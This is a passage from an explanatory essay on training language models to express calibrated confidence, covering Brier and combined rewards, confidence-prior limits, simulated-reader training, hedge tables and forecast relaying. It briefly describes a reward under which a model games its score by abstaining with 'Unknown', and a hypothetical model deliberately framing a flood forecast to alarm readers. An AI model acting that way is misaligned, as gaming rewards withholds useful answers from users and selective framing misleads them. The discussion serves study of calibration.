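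The essay also blames rewards that ignore the truth. But Tülu 3's last training stage rewarded verified answers, and confident errors still rose. Rewarding accuracy trains a model to answer correctly, but not to say when it is unsure. Models can also make things up without preference training. The base models in Huang and colleagues' study got 42–54% of the questions wrong, though they rarely gave their wrong answers a high probability.

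The essay is more convincing about wording. It describes a model whose internal confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated but who​se answers always take the form "The answer is X", so users can't tell that any of them are doubtful. Studies of output probabilities can't detect this problem. The best evidence that preference training contributes to it is still the bias in reward models and Zhou and colleagues' comparison of older models, though that comparison couldn't isolate the cause.

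The essay proposes measuring overconfidence by dividing how assertive an answer sounds by how well the evidence supports it, with 1 as the ideal, though it acknowledges that support is difficult to measure. The ratio could also mislead, because an answer that conveys 90% confidence on 60% support gets the same 1.5 as one that conveys 30% on 20%. The first overstates the probability by 30 points and the second by only 10, so subtracting would be a better measure.

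## Training models to state uncertainty accurately

Developers can train a model to report how sure it is by scoring the confidence it states as well as the answer it gives.

### Why a Brier penalty rewards honesty

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about the year a bridge opened. If training gives it one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it earns 0.6 points on average whether it states 60% confidence or 100%. This reward therefore doesn't correct overconfidence, though it doesn't directly encourage it either.

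Under a Brier penalty, a model that states confidence c loses (1 − c)² if its answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the algebra is the same as for a reader who misinterprets a forecast, and the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's average penalty is lowest when its stated probability, c, equals the true probability, p. If p is 60%, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40.

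But the model also chooses its answer, so it can remove the p(1 − p) term by making p zero. If it answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence and the grader counts that as wrong, its penalty is zero. An honest attempt at the bridge question has an expected penalty of 0.24, so a Brier penalty alone rewards the model for not trying to answer.

The remedy is to add back the point for a right answer. An honest model then expects

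p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model gains by finding the best answer it can and then stating its confidence truthfully. The relative size of the two parts matters, however. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model should then give up on any question it would probably get wrong.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues tested whether models really do this by training three small models with different rewards. The next table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that came with source passages. The researchers had removed two passages at random, which made a question harder if the model needed them.

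| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about half its accuracy on hard questions but only a sixth on easy ones, as expected from the formula. Someone might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. But on one set of mathematics problems, the same reward led the model to give up on nearly everything, including easy problems it could have got right about half the time. On another set it did almost no harm, so a bad incentive doesn't always harm a model.

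The model that Tan and colleagues trained for correctness alone was the most overconfident, while the combined reward produced good calibration with little loss of accuracy. They credit that reward to earlier work by Mehul Damani and colleagues.

The combined reward is also closely related to tests that penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A model that states 60% confidence in effect answers on every test with a threshold below 60% and abstains on the rest. If a grader averages the scores across all thresholds, weighting each by 2(1 − t), a right answer given with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², exactly as under the combined reward. A developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how cautious every user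 wants the model to be.

Other rewards also favor accurate confidence but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives a model with stated confidence c a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true probability p of being right is 60%, overstating it by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and understating it by 20 points lowers it by 0.038, whereas the Brier penalty increases by 0.04 in either case. The asymmetric reward might suit a medical chatbot whose overconfidence could hurt someone. However, on the easier problems in one mathematics set, accuracy was 33% with this reward and 53% with a reward for correctness alone, even though in theory the asymmetric reward should not encourage wrong answers.

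### The limits set by a model's starting habits

A reward can correct only the behaviour that a model tries during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a September 2026 paper, reports that before reinforcement learning began, three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when their answers were wrong.

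Under this kind of training, the push towards a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

push = probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of question, but says "95%" in 99 answers out of 100 and "30%" in the other one. The expected Brier penalty is clearly lower for "30%", but the training gradient towards that answer is only about 0.004. If the model gave each answer half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. The model could keep saying "95%" because it so rarely tries "30%".

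An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the combined reward still used a narrow range of confidence numbers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so users would have had little warning that it was wrong more often on the harder set.

One method adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 20 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The targets average 40%, which matches the model's success rate, and they train the model to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

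The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target confidence level, so the model practises stating low confidence as often as high. It learns the confidence figures from all the answers but the reasoning only from the correct ones, since imitating wrong solutions could make it worse at mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics: calibration error | Mathematics: AUROC | Other subjects: calibration error | Other subjects: AUROC |
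|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The two stages seem to have different effects. Fine-tuning alone made the model less overconfident in subjects outside mathematics but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss. Fine-tuning first also reduced calibration error with four other reinforcement-learning methods. However, the error outside mathematics was still large, at 0.18, and all the training problems were mathematical.

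The researchers also tried replacing percentages with "low", "medium" and "high". After both stages of training, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.16 with the three words and 0.09 with whole-number percentages.

### Training text through a simulated reader

A confidence figure beside a short answer is easy to score, but a paragraph may contain a dozen claims and no single probability. Band and colleagues therefore score the forecasts that someone makes after reading the paragraph. They applied the method to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

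First, the model writes several paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model then summarises them, using the share of paragraphs that make a claim as a measure of confidence in it. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary gives roughly those odds, in words or percentages. Fine-tuning the first model on these summaries teaches it to express its uncertainty in a single paragraph.

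The researchers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They turn a quiz question into a request for a paragraph, and the model writes the paragraph without seeing the question. A simulated reader receives both the question and the paragraph and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer.

For example, a paragraph on a patient's symptoms might lead the reader to give condition A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The reward is then ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the patient has A and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if the patient has C. A paragraph that sounded certain of A might lead the reader to give C only 1%, which would lower the reward to −4.61 if the patient had C. Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones.

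It also avoids the incentive to give up. The model can make the claim "my answer is right" false by answering badly, but it can't change which condition the patient has. If the model writes only that it knows nothing, the reader has to guess and the paragraph scores poorly.

Using people, or even a large model, as readers throughout training would be expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two small models to imitate a large model's forecasts. The first lists the answers a paragraph suggests, and the second estimates the probability of each.

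In the final test, the researchers told human readers to ignore what they already knew. The readers' forecasts had a calibration error of 0.116, compared with 0.404 for readers of text from a model trained only to be factually correct. Accuracy was about 60% in both cases. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, fine-tuning on the summaries, which reduced the error to 0.163.

The results were worse on unfamiliar material. With simulated readers, the error was 0.11 on trivia like the training questions, 0.21 on school science and 0.34 on biomedical questions, though the factual model did much worse on all three. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. A reader who trusted the text would have given the right answer almost no chance, even though the model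 had expressed uncertainty.

Simulated readers worked well here partly because many of the confidence statements were percentages, which programs and people interpret in much the same way. Words are riskier, since models tend to assign "possible" a probability about 14 points higher than people do. If the simulated reader did the same, its estimates could be perfectly calibrated while human readers' estimates were about 14 points too low.

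A single simulated reader also can't represent people's disagreement about what a word means. Developers could instead train the model with a group of simulated readers whose interpretations vary as much as people's do. The model would then receive a lower reward for using words that readers interpret differently, which would probably push it towards using numbers.

### Fine-tuning on matching hedges

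An approach that needs fewer resources is to write the hedges into the training examples. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* samples ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and estimates the model's internal confidence in an answer from how many of the other answers don't contradict it. It then looks up a hedge in a fixed table and has another model work it into the sentence. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it aims for wording that matches the model's confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

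| Internal confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

Fine-tuning on these examples raised the faithfulness of a 13-billion-parameter model from 0.52 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence. Prompting the original model to express uncertainty produced a score of only 0.58. Faithfulness also improved on two other sets of factual questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. All the questions had short answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a long report.

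The score measures whether the model uses words as the table defines them, and those definitions sometimes differ from ordinary English. People take "impossible" to mean a chance of about 1%, but the model learned to use it for anything up to 10%, and a third of its answers to the main set of questions contained it. One answer read, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader would reasonably conclude that the model had ruled Michell out, when his name was only its guess. "I don't know who directed it" would be more helpful.

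The researchers also tested a table made up entirely of other phrases, such as "doubtful" and "good chance", and instructed the language model that judged the wording to expect them. The score was 0.80. This shows that a model can learn a different table about equally well, but not which table people would understand better.

### Learning confidence first and wording later

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that separates assigning confidence from putting it into words. A model first learns to put a confidence figure after every sentence. Another model then replaces the figures with hedges that suit the reader.

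The main reward in the first stage is 1 − (c − g)², where c is the stated confidence and g is the internal confidence, which the researchers estimate by sampling more answers. The model also receives smaller rewards for correct answers and for calibration, which discourage it from becoming faithful but useless.

During training, the model also predicts how well its figures match its internal confidence, and answers with accurate predictions get extra weight. Suppose an answer has four sentences and three of the figures are close enough to count as matches, so the true score is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.65, the accuracy of its prediction is 1 − (0.65 − 0.75)² = 0.99. If it predicted 0, the accuracy is only 0.44. When an answer's figures match better than average, training multiplies the answer's advantage on the main reward by 1 plus this accuracy, which is 1.99 in the first case and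 1.44 in the second.

This feedback seems to improve faithfulness. On a similar scale, averaged over ten sets of questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.83 with the feedback. A Llama model's scores were 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84, respectively. GPT-5, with a prompt designed to improve its hedging, scored 0.61. But greater faithfulness doesn't always bring better calibration. The Llama model's Brier score was worse with the feedback (0.26) than without it (0.20).

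For the second stage, Liu and colleagues sorted hedges into bands 5 points wide, using people's average ratings of what each hedge conveys. The rewriting model receives up to 20 hedges from the matching band and a description of the audience, so a developer can have the same answer rewritten for a student or a consultant without retraining the first model. The rewritten answers scored 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, which suggests that rewriting lost little on average, though a language model judged the wording.

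In a small human comparison, three graduate students who worked with language models compared the rewritten answers with answers from the hedge-table method on 120 examples. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred the rewritten answers 98% of the time for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. They agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

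This is convincing evidence that the new answers read better, although the older method was a weak baseline that produced sentences such as "It is very likely that I do not have enough information". But nobody asked the students to estimate a probability from the text, so we can't tell from the comparison whether they understood the model's confidence correctly.

Varied wording may make it harder for readers to tell how confident a model is. If a model expresses 40% confidence as "my tentative understanding" in one sentence and "I wouldn't stake much on that" in the next, a reader may think it is less confident in the second claim. Intelligence agencies prescribe a small vocabulary to prevent this. Confidence bands 5 percentage points wide are also much too narrow for readers to recover from the wording, since readers disagree by more than that about the meaning of a word as common as "likely".

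### Relaying a forecast that someone else made

These experiments mainly trained models to state their own confidence accurately. None of them gave a model a forecast to pass on, and the methods don't carry over directly to that task, because a model has nothing to estimate when a weather service has already supplied "30%".

Training for faithfulness could even confuse readers. When a model writes "The weather service puts the chance of rain at 30%", its internal confidence in that sentence may be 99%, because it repeats the figure in every sample. A rewriting model trained to express this confidence might produce "There is almost certainly a 30% chance of rain", and a hurried reader could remember only "almost certainly" and "rain".

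Band and colleagues' simulated reader is easier to adapt. The reader would estimate the chance of rain, q, from the model's text, and the penalty would be (q − p)², where p is the supplied forecast. Developers could score the text without waiting to see whether it rained, and a well-written forecast wouldn't score worse because it did. They could also invent thousands of forecasts to train on.

Such training might help with the text around a probability, where vivid details can distort readers' impression of the number. For the probability itself, copying the figure is simpler and more reliable. If an organisation insists on words, ordinary software can look up the phrase in a fixed table and require the model to use it. Readers will still interpret the phrase differently from one another, but the model won't add further inconsistency.

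Software can also check the finished text. Suppose the forecast is a 30% chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain on a particular street in Eugene between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. tomorrow, and a model writes:

> The weather service gives Eugene a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Showers are likely in the afternoon, so take an umbrella.

Comparing each probability and the event it describes with the original forecast is a better check than searching for the number alone. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, a search for "30%" would accept both a correct draft and one that says "a 30% chance of staying dry", which reverses the forecast.

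| Part of the forecast | Original | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 30% | Pass |
| Amount and place | At least 0.01 inch on one street | "Rain" in "Eugene" | Fail |
| Period | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. | "Tomorrow", then "in the afternoon" | Fail |
| Probability words | None | "Likely", officially 60–70% | Fail |

The program should accept "a 70% chance of less than that or none", because it follows from the forecast. It should reject the claim about afternoon showers, because the forecast doesn't include their timing. A reader who relied on the word "likely" might expect a 70% chance of rain, even though the correct number was in the previous sentence.

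To catch subtler problems, the program could hide the figure and ask several simulated readers what chance of rain the remaining text implies. It would reject the draft if they answered 65% on average and accept it if they said they couldn't tell. The developer would first need to confirm that these readers respond much as people do.

The program can replace a rejected draft with a fixed sentence that gives the place, the period, the amount and both probabilities, 30% and 70%. With this fallback, the check doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose 50 drafts in 1,000 distort the forecast, and the check catches 90% of them but also rejects 10% of the good ones. Only five of the 860 drafts it let through would be misleading. The fixed sentence would also replace 95 good drafts. It would be duller, but readers would still get the right forecast.

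### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on how their models should express uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, advises a model to communicate uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. It suggests phrases such as "I think" for a best guess that could easily be wrong, and an explicit "I don't know" when the model has no good guess. It also ranks the possible results, from best to worst:

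1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The order is sensible, but a developer who turned it into a reward would also have to decide how many points separate the results. Suppose a confident correct answer earns 4 points, a hedged correct answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, it earns 4p points on average when stated confidently and 1 + 2p when hedged. Answering confidently earns the most when p is above 50%, and not answering earns the most when p is below 50%, so hedging is never the best choice.

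Larger penalties for mistakes would change this. If the five results earned 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points, a model would score best by hedging whenever its chance of being right was between about 38% and 88%. Even then, "I think" would cover a range of 50 percentage points, and a user who needed to know where in that range the chance fell would need a more precise statement.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and tells it not to deliberately create false impressions, including through selective framing or technically true statements. The second rule also applies to forecasts the model is given. A model would break it by deliberately writing the alarming paragraph about Millbrook to make people expect a flood, even though the 30% was correct and every sentence could be true. A model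 that wrote the same paragraph by accident would mislead readers just as much, so it is worth checking the text as well as the model's intentions.
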